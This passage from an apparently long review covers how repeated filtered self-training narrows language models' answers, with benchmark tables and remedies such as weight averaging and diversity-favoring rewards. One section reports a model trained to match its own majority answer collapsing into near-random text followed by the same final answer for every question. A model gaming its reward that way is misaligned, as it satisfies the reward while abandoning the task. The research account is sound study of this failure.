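| 0 | 41.9 | 76.0 | 0.90 | 5.70 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 0.84 | 7.14 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 1.00 | 9.20 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 | 1.10 | 9.20 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 | 1.14 | 7.85 |

The tests had only 500 questions for GSM8K and 140 for the contests, so they could have missed a modest loss. The last-round drop on the contests amounts to two problems. Part of the first-round jump on GSM8K may reflect better formatting, because Costello and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its format also matched. Song and colleagues saw their smaller models gain more in the first round than the filter could explain, and traced the excess to the models learning the required answer format.

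### What the loop does without a reward

A stable pass@k can hide a loss of variety, because filtering may raise pass@k while retraining lowers it. Costello and colleagues also trained the small Gemma model on 2,000 of its own GSM8K answers without removing the wrong ones. Pass@1 rose to 45.1%, but pass@20 fell from 76.0% to 71.6%. Training on the same amount of filtered data raised pass@20 to 83.0%.

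They also varied the amount of data in a single round. As the number of filtered self-generated solutions grew from 2,000 to 6,000, pass@20 fell from 83.0% to 81.0%. With human-written solutions, it rose from 83.0% to 85.6%, although pass@1 stayed near 44%. The differences are small, but they suggest the model's own solutions cover fewer approaches than human-written ones.

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment without any reward. They continued pre-training OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three rounds, each time on a billion tokens of the current model's own text. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text the researchers supplied as a prompt. The larger model also got worse.

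The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of texts, measured after converting the texts to vectors. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the score fell steadily from 0.242 to about 0.20 with short or long prompts, and to 0.218 without a prompt. The larger model's score without a prompt rose at first, then fell slightly below its starting value. Drift cannot explain a steady change in widespread features of the text, because a billion tokens contain far too many samples for chance to have that effect. A systematic bias in sampling or fitting is more likely.

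In one round with the smaller model, the researchers generated three times as much text as they needed and kept a third of it according to perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. Keeping the most predictable third gave a higher diversity score than using no filter (0.246 compared with 0.234), although one might expect it to reduce variety. Keeping the least predictable third gave 0.214. Neither filter improved on the original model's benchmark average.

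Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between diversity and benchmark scores, and concluded that lost diversity was probably not the main reason for the decline. They pointed to poor quality instead. As judge, GPT-4o chose the original training text over the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three.

### Correct answers become more alike

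Wu and colleagues measured the variety of a model's solutions more directly than pass@k, which does not show whether the model can solve a problem in several ways or only one. At each stage, they drew 50 answers per problem from Mistral-7B, on tasks that included math, programming and common-sense questions, and separated the correct answers from the wrong ones. Within each group, they counted distinct word sequences and, for GSM8K, distinct equations, and they used vectors to compare the answers' meanings. All three measures of variety fell over the rounds for both correct and wrong answers.

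Two of the measures exaggerate the loss of diversity among correct answers. They divide the number of distinct items by the total, so the score falls when the model gives more correct answers. If a model's correct answers always contain the same five equations, the score is 0.5 when the equations appear ten times and 0.25 when they appear twenty times. This bias should be small for Mistral on GSM8K, where accuracy rose only from 61.8% to 68.9%. The measure that compares meanings does not have this bias, and its score also fell. Wrong answers became fewer, so the bias should have raised their scores, but those fell too.

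The loss of diversity among correct answers is therefore probably real, and an ideal pass/fail filter would not have caused it. Drift may account for part of it. If about 30 of the 50 answers to a problem are correct and the model fits them exactly, drift removes 13% of the variety in a neutral trait over four rounds. It removes more on harder problems, which have fewer correct answers.

The sampling temperature could have a greater effect. Wu and colleagues sampled training answers at a temperature of 0.75, which makes the model's most likely outputs even more likely. Suppose a model is twice as likely to use method A as method B, and the choice depends on a single token. At this temperature, the ratio in the samples is 2.5 to one. If the model learns that ratio and each later round sharpens it again, the ratio reaches nine to one after four rounds. This happens even with a perfect checker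 and unlimited samples. Unlike drift, it favors the same method in every run. Singh, Costello, Song and Ding, each with colleagues, also used temperatures of 0.7 or 0.8, so the same effect should occur in their models.

Wu and colleagues argue that the loop mainly teaches a model to select answers it could already give. They collected the test problems that a later model solved with its most probable answer but the first model did not. With up to 64 tries, the first model solved nearly all of them. This fits the theory, in which filtering moves probability towards answers the model already produces. The test is somewhat lenient, though, because a problem that becomes easy after a few rounds was probably already close to what the first model could solve.

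Costello and colleagues also report less varied outputs, though they give no direct measurement. They describe rising pass@1 with flat pass@20 as a possible form of mode collapse, but consider it acceptable in mathematics and programming, where correctness matters more than variety. Their results are compatible with Wu's, because a model that loses one of two methods for solving a problem can still solve it with the other, so pass@k doesn't change.

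### Hard problems drop out of the training data

Ding and colleagues studied variety across problems. When only a few answers are sampled per problem, hard problems often contribute nothing to the training set. The researchers therefore compared the usual eight samples per problem with a method that drew up to 128 on problems where fewer than half of the answers were correct. The scores are averages over three math test sets.

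| Model | Score after training on human solutions | 8 draws: problems solved | 8 draws: score | Up to 128 draws: problems solved | Up to 128 draws: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0 | 52.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.3 | 68.6% | 36.9 | 88.7% | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 50.0 | 79.8% | 52.2 | 92.2% | 52.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3 | 61.9% | 25.2 | 85.1% | 28.3 |

Every model solved many more training problems with extra draws. The extra draws clearly improved the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral but barely changed those of the other two models, so missing hard problems can explain only part of the plateau. With one or two draws per problem, three of the four models performed worse than after training on human solutions alone.

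Hints worked better than brute-force sampling. Llama 2 reached a score of 25.9 with less than a quarter of the samples when it received the opening steps of a reference solution to problems it kept failing. But the hints contain human-written reasoning, so they add information that filtering alone cannot.

The title refers to a distribution whose tail narrows from round to round, but the paper's direct evidence is a comparison between self-generated solutions and the original human ones. The self-generated set has fewer hard problems, shorter solutions and less surprising text. This shows a bias towards easy problems, but not that the bias grows with each round. The lower surprise is weak evidence because the researchers measured it with a language model, and such models tend to assign high probability to machine-written text.

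Wu and colleagues found a related loss when they trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy fell over the rounds of filtered fine-tuning, and the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy on MATH rose, but the answers still became less varied. That run also alternated filtered fine-tuning with DPO and updated only a small set of added weights, so model size may not explain the different result.

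### Which design choices explain the disagreement

Results were mixed both for studies that restarted from the base model in each round and for those that continued from the latest weights. The Singh and Ding teams restarted, while the Wu and Costello teams continued, and each pair includes one favorable and one unfavorable study. Restarting does seem to protect abilities outside the training task. When Singh's team compared the two options on programming, the results on APPS were similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. They also saw no major decline on 23 varied reasoning tasks. Continuing from the latest weights may therefore have contributed to Mistral's decline on unfamiliar algebra.

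The amount of training differs far more. Costello and colleagues trained once on each of 2,000 GSM8K answers per round, with a very low learning rate. Wu's recipe samples 50 answers for each of about 7,500 problems, keeps every correct one, and trains on them three times. At a pass rate of 60%, a round would keep about 225,000 answers, and the three passes would give more than 300 times as many training examples as a Gemma round. Light training resembles smoothing, so the Gemma models should lose variety more slowly, but no experiment here varies only the amount of training.

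Keeping one answer per problem, as in the Gemma experiments, should make drift fastest, but only in the choice between answers to a particular training problem. The researchers measured pass@20 on test problems, where the model relies on habits learned from all 2,000 training answers, too many for noticeable drift in four rounds. Stable results on test problems are therefore weak evidence about drift on the training problems.

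None of these studies isolates the effect of removing duplicates. Costello and colleagues keep one unique solution per problem, which limits how much a common solution can dominate. Singh and colleagues keep up to ten solutions per problem, a cap meant partly to keep the training set diverse, but all ten can be near-copies of each other.

The choice of judge matters more than the value of k. A test at k = 20 could miss a loss that appears only at k = 128, but the Qwen model trained with reference answers showed no loss even at k = 128.

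The evaluation temperature may have made the PaLM 2 result look better than it was. Singh and colleagues sampled training answers at temperature 0.7 but compared pass@k at 1.0. Training on lower-temperature samples makes a model less random at any given temperature, so the fine-tuned model may have avoided errors from random sampling that the base model made at 1.0. A fairer comparison would test each model at its own best temperature.

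Even so, the PaLM 2 model kept some useful variety. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples gave 48.8% accuracy on MATH, compared with 41.9% for a single answer from the third-round model. Voting could improve accuracy only because samples for the same problem sometimes led to different answers.

Differences in the number of rounds are too small to explain much. On MATH, though, later rounds helped more than enlarging the first. One round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, while the second and third ordinary rounds reached 41.0% and 41.9%. On APPS, the second round made test results worse while training results kept improving, so Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting.

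### Do gains shrink with the variance of the reward?

The theory predicts smaller gains as the answers' rewards become more alike. The main measure in *Mind the Gap* is the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all answers. This gap is how much accuracy would rise in one round if the model fit the approved answers exactly. When the Qwen models reasoned step by step before judging, the gap on GSM8K shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the rate was similar for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

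The gap closed after one round when the 7-billion-parameter model scored answers by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct" and kept the highest-scoring ones. Song and colleagues found that, for many problems, this filter keeps answers that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which leaves little variation within those problems for the next round. The step-by-step judge changes the mix of right and wrong answers only slightly on most problems and takes longer to exhaust the variation. This difference matches the theory's account of strict and lenient filters. Lost variation is only part of the explanation, because the gap also closes if the answers still differ but the judge's scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

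PaLM 2 also improved most on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, the range in which a pass/fail reward varies most. Problems solved more often had less room to improve, which would explain part of this pattern.

A graded reward allows a better test. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The model made four attempts at each of 145,000 proofs. If the shortest valid attempt was at least 20% shorter than the original, it went into the training set. The next round began from the shortened proofs and the latest weights. Length still distinguishes between valid proofs, whereas a filter that checked only validity would soon have had nothing to select, since a copy of the original proof would pass.

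The table shows the average percentage reduction in length on two sets of test proofs. An invalid attempt counts as no reduction. The difference between the best of 32 attempts and a single attempt roughly indicates how much the reward varies.

| Round | miniF2F: single attempt | Best of 32 | Difference | PutnamBench: single attempt | Best of 32 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6 | 56.2 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 20.5 | 16.6 |
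| 1 | 33.4 | 67.0 | 33.6 | 5.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 45.1 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 6.9 | 24.7 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 72.3 | 23.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 | 18.1 |

On miniF2F, the difference shrank, and the single-attempt gains fell from 15.8 points in the first round to 11.7 and then 3.9. On PutnamBench, where the difference held steady, the gains were 1.3, 1.7 and 1.3 points. The gains followed the variation in reward on both benchmarks, as the theory predicts.

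The miniF2F results are close to the straight line predicted for normally distributed rewards. For such rewards, the best of 32 lies about 2.1 standard deviations above the average. By that estimate, the standard deviation fell by 7.4 points while the average rose by 31.4, a gain of 4.2 points for each point of standard deviation lost. The theory predicts a gain of 3.4 when a filter keeps the best of four. The agreement may be partly luck, because the rewards are not normally distributed and the starting proofs changed from round to round.

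PutnamBench does not follow the line, probably because its proofs are much longer and most attempts at them fail. In a later test of the third-round model, 63% of attempts on miniF2F were valid, compared with 27% on PutnamBench. When most attempts fail, raising the share that are valid increases the variation in reward, as it does for a pass/fail reward when the success rate is below 50%.

Gains had slowed by the time training stopped after three rounds, but much shorter proofs were still available. Applying the third-round model repeatedly to its own shortest results cut the average miniF2F proof to 75 tokens, compared with 153 for the best of 32 attempts in a single pass.

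Gu and colleagues also switched to reinforcement learning after the second round. On PutnamBench, the average reduction from a single attempt rose from 6.9% to 14.9%, but the reduction from the best of 32 attempts fell from 24.7% to 21.1%. The model could no longer find some of the better proofs it found before, which meets both conditions for premature convergence. On miniF2F, the best-of-32 result hardly changed.

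### A longer run with an unreliable reward

Three or four rounds are too few to show the long-run outcome. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter math model for much longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using reinforcement learning, which takes hundreds of smaller steps. The model generated 32 answers to each problem and was rewarded for those that matched the most common final answer. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. A model trained on the true answers kept improving past that point.

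As with the Qwen models, the outcome depended on whether the reward was reliable. A model that gives the same final answer to every question earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. The full text would therefore have had high entropy even though the answers had become identical. For the model trained on true answers, they report accuracy but not variety, so that model may also have lost alternative methods.

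## Language-model experiments: what speeds or slows the narrowing

The studies of repeated filtering differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Other studies have changed one part of the training at a time, but most of them used GRPO, DPO or similar methods, so their results apply only partly to plain filtered fine-tuning. They also used small models, of at most eight billion parameters, most of which are now outdated.

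Most of the changes they tried have a counterpart in evolutionary search.

| Change to the training | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Keeping a larger or smaller share of the samples | The elite fraction |
| Learning from failures as well as successes | None in CEM, which discards failures |
| Stopping early, or skipping solved problems | Ending a run before drift takes hold |
| Averaging with older weights, or penalizing distance from them | Smoothing |
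| Training on samples from all earlier rounds | Smoothing at a falling rate |
| Favoring rare good answers | Fitness sharing, which lowers the score of crowded solutions |

### The share kept

de Vries and colleagues varied the share kept on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. A model with three billion parameters saw a picture of the grid and chose one direction per turn. The filter drew random groups of five attempts from a store of the latest 2,000 and kept the best one, two or three of each group. Each update used about 128 kept attempts in all three versions, so only the share changed.

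Keeping one or two of five matched the success rates of GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older reinforcement-learning method that needs a second network to predict rewards). With three, the success rate rose to about 40% and then fell to zero.

The mildest filter failed because many groups had too few successes to fill the places it kept. It filled the remaining places with failures, and the model learned to imitate them. The table gives the expected share of failures among the kept attempts.

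| Success rate in the store | Keep 1 of 5 | Keep 2 of 5 | Keep 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 21% | 37% |
| 10% | 59% | 75% | 83% |

As the success rate falls, failures make up more of the training data, which can lower the rate further. This can't be the whole explanation, because even with three of five attempts kept, a model that fitted the kept attempts exactly would improve from 40% to 63%, or from 10% to 17%. De Vries and colleagues call the collapse a finite-sample effect, which a larger store would dampen. The mildest filter raises the success rate least, so noise and fitting errors can most easily cancel its gains.

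Classically, keeping too few samples risks drift, which makes the successes alike, and keeping more slows it. On Sokoban, the collapse came from keeping more samples, including failures that a strict enough pass mark would have rejected. This result supports the classical advice to keep less than half, but for a different reason: on a slope, a lenient filter makes the search stall, whereas here the model lost the ability to solve the puzzles at all. The Sokoban results are success rates, so they don't show how varied the successful solutions were.

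The same method did well on Search-R1, a task in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Keeping the best of every four attempts gave 35.5% accuracy on more than 50,000 test questions, compared with published results of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. De Vries and colleagues treat this as matching the published results rather than beating them. It shows that a fairly strict filter need not reduce accuracy, but they again report no measure of variety.

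A small simulation gives more direct evidence. In it, the player cannot tell three positions apart, and the best strategy is to choose randomly, going right 59% of the time. Averaged over a range of learning rates, the filter came closer to that rate than GRPO or DPO did, so it kept more of the randomness the task required.

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, varied the number of answers drawn per question while training Mistral-7B on math problems for up to six rounds. They used DPO plus the usual supervised loss on the correct answers, with at most five pairs of a right and a wrong answer per question. When they drew 50 answers instead of 10, the share of distinct word sequences among correct answers fell from 0.345 to 0.309 on GSM8K and from 0.647 to 0.612 on MATH.

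Drift does not predict this, because the number of samples drawn has no effect on a neutral trait when the number kept stays the same. The amount of training is a more likely cause. A question produces training pairs only if the model gives both right and wrong answers to it, so drawing more samples produces more pairs and more training per round. Accuracy also rose slightly, as expected with more training. The comparison is imperfect because it uses the most accurate round of each run, which may differ between runs.

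### Training only on successes

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with methods that also learn from failures. They drew four answers per prompt for RAFT and GRPO, and tuned each method's settings separately. Their improved version of RAFT, called RAFT++, corrects for changes in the model since it produced the samples. Within each update, it also stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by 20%. The table gives average accuracy on three math benchmarks.

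| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Successes | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Successes | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Both | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Both | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Discarding the failures therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. RAFT++ improved faster for about the first 100 steps, then slowed as its entropy settled at a low level, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped exploring. Entropy also falls as a model makes fewer mistakes, but the two methods reached similar accuracy, so this probably explains little of the difference in entropy.

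A test of this explanation on the Llama model raised the limit on a token's growth in probability from 20% to 28%. Entropy stayed higher, and RAFT++ improved more in the later stages. The limit mainly restrains rare tokens. Under the 20% limit, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can reach 100% without hitting the limit. Raising the limit lets rare choices that led to success spread faster.

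An exact filter would preserve the ratio between two correct methods, so why should training on successes narrow the model at all? One reason is that small gradient steps behave differently from an exact fit. Suppose a model uses method A in 40% of its answers, method B in 20%, and makes a mistake in the other 40%. Give each option its own adjustable score s, with probability proportional to e^s. Training on a sampled success raises the score of that option and lowers the scores of the others. On average, the score of a correct method with probability p changes in proportion to

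p × (1 − q),

where q is the success rate. Method A's score rises twice as fast as B's, so A pulls ahead. With tiny steps and unlimited samples, the ratio grows from 2:1 to about 3:1 by the time mistakes are down to 10%, and to about 8:1 when they are down to 1%. Training to convergence on one large batch of successes would instead leave it at 2:1. Ollivier and colleagues saw the same weakness of the ordinary gradient when it lost one of two equally good solutions.

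This effect doesn't explain the difference between RAFT and GRPO, because subtracting the average reward doesn't change the direction of the average step on a prompt. Drift may explain some of it. When all four answers to a prompt are correct, RAFT still trains on them and reinforces whatever mix it happened to sample, whereas GRPO makes no update. At an 80% success rate, all four answers are correct on 41% of prompts.

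Training on failures can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues found that leaving out prompts whose four answers were all wrong clearly raised REINFORCE's reward during training, while leaving out those whose answers were all right did not help much. Leaving out both brought REINFORCE up to GRPO's level, with 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the Llama model. GRPO skips both kinds automatically, so much of its advantage over REINFORCE comes from the choice of prompts. A pass mark also skips the prompts with only wrong answers.

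### Training on problems the model has already solved

If accidental mixes on solved problems cause drift, skipping those problems should preserve variety. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar recommendation based on a different argument. This is not the Yuan team that named rejection sampling fine-tuning. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.

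In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight answers per problem. Between the fifth and last epochs, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight.

Yuan and colleagues start their explanation from the slope of pass@k. If a problem's success rate is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already within about 10^−15 of 1. So once a model has solved a problem in one of eight attempts, more training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the answers more alike. They call this overtraining.

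However, one success in eight attempts may be luck. If the true success rate on a problem is 0.1%, the model has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, yet its pass@256 is only 23%, so more training on that problem would help. Yuan and colleagues allow for luck by using a uniform prior over success rates, but this may still understate the role of luck if many training problems are very hard.

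They also ran an experiment that tests this account. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and by more as the number of successes rose.

Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much its pass@k could still improve. At the setting they used, a problem with no successes out of eight gets a weight of about 6, one success gets 2.1, two get 0.7 and three get 0.2. Problems with more successes are skipped. They added the method to W-RF, a variant of REINFORCE that already gives successes less weight than failures. The table compares the method with simpler remedies applied to W-RF.

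| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| W-RF, 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| W-RF, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Boundary gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Stopping after five passes recovered most of the lost pass@256 on OlympiadBench and half of it on MinervaMath, but lowered pass@1 by two to three points. Zheng and Doerr's restarts also rely on stopping early.

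These remedies must address some cause besides drift. GRPO makes no update when all eight answers are correct, yet its pass@256 on MATH-500 still fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. The gradient effect described above also operates on partly solved problems, which GRPO does train on. Because the benchmark problems are not in the training set, the narrowing must have spread through the shared weights.

The results from *DIVE* fit the overtraining account. Over the rounds of ordinary training, variety among correct answers fell by 43.8% on the easiest questions (those the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time) and by 19.7% on the hardest.

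This result appears to conflict with that of Xiong and colleagues, who found that training on prompts with only wrong answers was harmful, but the two teams measured different things. On such a prompt, training can only make the sampled mistakes less likely, which spreads their probability over all other answers, including many other mistakes. This does little to improve accuracy on a single attempt and may even reduce it, but it can make a rare correct answer easier to find in 256 attempts. Xiong and colleagues tracked reward and accuracy, so they would have seen only the harm to single attempts.

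### Returning towards an earlier model

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tried something similar to smoothing. They averaged the weights of two saved copies of a network, one from after the first pass over the data and one from the end of supervised training.

The training data were 30,000 rephrased problems with worked solutions, none written by the model. There was no reward filter, but the model's outputs still became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning. Pass@1 kept improving while pass@32 peaked early. Supervised training can therefore narrow a model without any selection, at least over ten passes through the same data.

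A half-and-half average of the two copies nearly always did well on both pass@1 and pass@k. With the best mixing weights, the average had a higher pass@1 than the final copy and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH-500, it scored 5% to 7% higher when the researchers chose among many samples by voting or with a reward model. It was also a better starting point for GRPO than either copy, reaching higher accuracy with less data. The final copy improved slowly during GRPO, which Dang and colleagues attribute to its narrow range of answers.

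Averaging the weights did more than smooth the output probabilities. The averaged network's pass@1 was higher than either copy's, whereas it would have fallen between the two if the network had drawn half its answers from each. Averaging must therefore also have removed some errors, an effect that is specific to neural-network weights and has no equivalent in averaging probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature restored variety but reduced accuracy.

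Dang and colleagues also proved that reinforcement learning does not restore variety in a simple case. The model chooses among several equally good options and one bad one, each with its own score. Under REINFORCE or GRPO with small enough steps and no KL penalty, the model is certain to end up always choosing a single good option. The proof shows first that the bad option disappears, and then that the gradient effect gives a more common good option at least as much gain on average as a rarer one, while drift from random variation in the updates continues until one option dominates.

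With a KL penalty, REINFORCE instead keeps the good options in their starting proportions. The penalty prevents further loss of variety but cannot add any that the starting model lacks. This agrees with the formula for the ideal penalized model. However, the result applies only to the final state and doesn't show how much variety a model loses in a few hundred steps.

Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original model in each round with continuing from the previous round's model, but they measured only success rates. Whether restarting also preserves variety remains largely untested.

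A developer can reuse older samples instead of going back to older weights. Qin and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging the pool of answers from 10 to 60 per question over six rounds. One added ten new answers each round and kept all the old ones, which took 60 draws per question. The other drew a fresh pool from the current model each round, starting with 10 answers and adding ten more each time, which took 210 draws. With the same selection rule, the pool that kept old answers produced more variety on every measure.

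The theory predicts this because once a model has nearly lost a method, more draws from it will rarely bring the method back, but samples from before the loss still contain it. Old data alone were less reliable. With ten draws per question and no selection for variety, they slightly raised the share of distinct word sequences on GSM8K but slightly lowered it on MATH.

Keeping old samples also slows useful change, as smoothing does. In another simulation by de Vries and colleagues, the model chose between two options that both nearly always succeeded. When the store kept every past sample, the model went on choosing almost at random unless the success rates differed by about ten percentage points, and even then it shifted only slightly towards the better option. Each new batch made up a smaller share of the store than the one before, so the model mostly imitated its own early behavior.

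### Selecting for variety

The remaining remedies directly favor uncommon good answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how DPO chooses its pairs. Ordinary DPO uses the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, while DivPO uses the rarest good answer and the most common poor answer.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any output in the right format earned full reward, so the name was close to a neutral trait. The experiment also included filtered fine-tuning on the model's own valid outputs. The paper measures variety as the number of distinct names divided by the number of valid outputs. The last column converts this ratio back into the number of distinct names.

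| Training | Valid outputs out of 10,000 | Distinct names per valid output | Distinct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,551 | 30.5% | about 1,390 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 9,958 | 22.2% | about 2,210 |
| DPO on fresh samples | 9,999 | 11.6% | about 1,160 |
| DivPO on fresh samples | 9,980 | 52.0% | about 5,190 |

Filtered fine-tuning reduced variety by the paper's measure, the ratio of distinct names to valid outputs, even though the model produced more distinct names than before. The ratio fell because the number of valid outputs more than doubled, and names repeat more often in a larger sample. The distribution of names may have hardly changed, as the theory predicts for a pass mark when chance plays little part. DPO's loss of variety is real, because it produced fewer distinct names from more valid outputs. DivPO's gain is also real, because it produced far more distinct names than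 the other trained models from about the same number of valid outputs.

A graded reward gave a different result. Lanchantin and colleagues had a model suggest keywords for a story, drew 100 answers per title, and fine-tuned on the one a reward model scored highest. The original model then wrote a paragraph from each set of keywords. Across 16 stories per title, the number of distinct words fell from 766 to 704. Both counts come from the same number of stories, so they don't have the problem of the name ratio. The theory predicts this difference between keeping only the best answer and applying a pass mark.

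DivPO could raise variety above the original model's, but its stories earned lower reward scores. When it treated answers in the top 20% of the reward range as good, the stories had 784 distinct words and scored slightly below the original model's. With the top 50%, they had 921 distinct words, and the score fell by about 5%. The method thus counts more answers as equally good, and the developer decides how much quality to give up for variety.

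Qin and colleagues also selected for variety. They removed outliers, which are often poor answers, then built a training set one answer at a time, each time adding the answer that made the set most varied. In early trials, selecting for variety without removing outliers had hurt accuracy. The table shows the results with 50 draws per question.

| Training set | GSM8K distinct sequences | GSM8K pass@50 | MATH distinct sequences | MATH pass@50 |
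|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.309 | 97.5% | 0.612 | 60.6% |
| Selected for variety | 0.440 | 97.6% | 0.694 | 59.4% |
| Selected, with old answers | 0.448 | 97.2% | 0.692 | 58.6% |

The measure of distinct sequences covers only correct answers. The selection rule uses the same measure, but variety also rose on measures the rule did not use, including the number of distinct chains of equations. However, the models did not solve more problems in 50 attempts, and on MATH they solved slightly fewer. Using more varied expressions or methods on problems a model can already solve does not necessarily help it solve others.

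### Rewarding rare correct answers

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, changed the reward instead of the selection. Their method is closer to fitness sharing and, despite its name, is not smoothing in the sense used for CEM.

They attribute the loss of variety to two biases. First, a common correct answer is more likely to appear in the sample than a rare one. With 16 draws, an answer with a probability of 10% appears at least once 81% of the time, and one with a probability of 1% appears 15% of the time. This bias can reduce variety among correct answers, because those that never appear receive no reward. Second, training raises the probability of each correct answer in proportion to its starting probability. But a proportional rise leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged, as in ideal filtering, so this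 bias does not by itself reduce variety among them.

Their remedy adds a bonus of −γ ln p(y) to the reward for each correct answer y, which is larger for rarer answers. If p₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the KL penalty, the ideal trained model then gives correct answers probabilities proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 − γ/β).

When γ is half of β, two correct answers whose probabilities start at a ratio of 2:1 end at 1.4:1. When γ equals β, all correct answers become equally likely. The method can therefore make a model more varied than it started, which a KL penalty alone cannot do. Wrong answers get the opposite adjustment, a penalty that is larger for rarer ones. In practice, Gai and colleagues add these terms to GRPO and use the current model's probabilities.

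On several math benchmarks and models, this raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points compared with ordinary GRPO. A comparison with the starting model used up to 8,192 attempts per problem. The table gives the change in pass@k, in points.

| Attempts per problem | GRPO | GRPO with the adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 512 | +9.1 | +9.7 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
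| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Ordinary GRPO caused a net loss of solutions that the starting model could find with thousands of attempts, and the adjusted reward avoided that loss. A test that stopped at 512 attempts would have shown almost no difference between the two.

Better results alone don't show that variety among correct answers caused them, since the penalty on wrong answers also changes the training. Either adjustment alone worked less well than both together. In an experiment that bears more directly on the mechanism, Gai and colleagues added a simple entropy bonus, which rewards variety in all answers, right or wrong, and compared its effect across four kinds of puzzle. They also estimated how many different correct solutions a typical problem has.

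| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Math problems | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown with three or four numbers | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, often in many possible ways. The bonus helped on tasks with many correct solutions and hurt on tasks with few, presumably because most of the added variety then consisted of mistakes. There were only four tasks, and they differ in more than the number of solutions, but the pattern is what one would expect if variety helps mainly by keeping more correct solutions within reach.

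## Observations of released models and the rival explanations

Released language models often give the same answers to open-ended questions, both across repeated attempts and across models from different companies. This repetition is easy to measure but hard to trace to filtered fine-tuning, because a released model has been through several kinds of training and at least four other mechanisms could have narrowed its range of answers.

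### Repeated answers and narrowed opinions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real messages to a chatbot, such as a request for a motto. Each model answered each request 50 times. They compared the answers as vectors, with scores close to 1 for answers with similar content. For 25 leading models, now outdated, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

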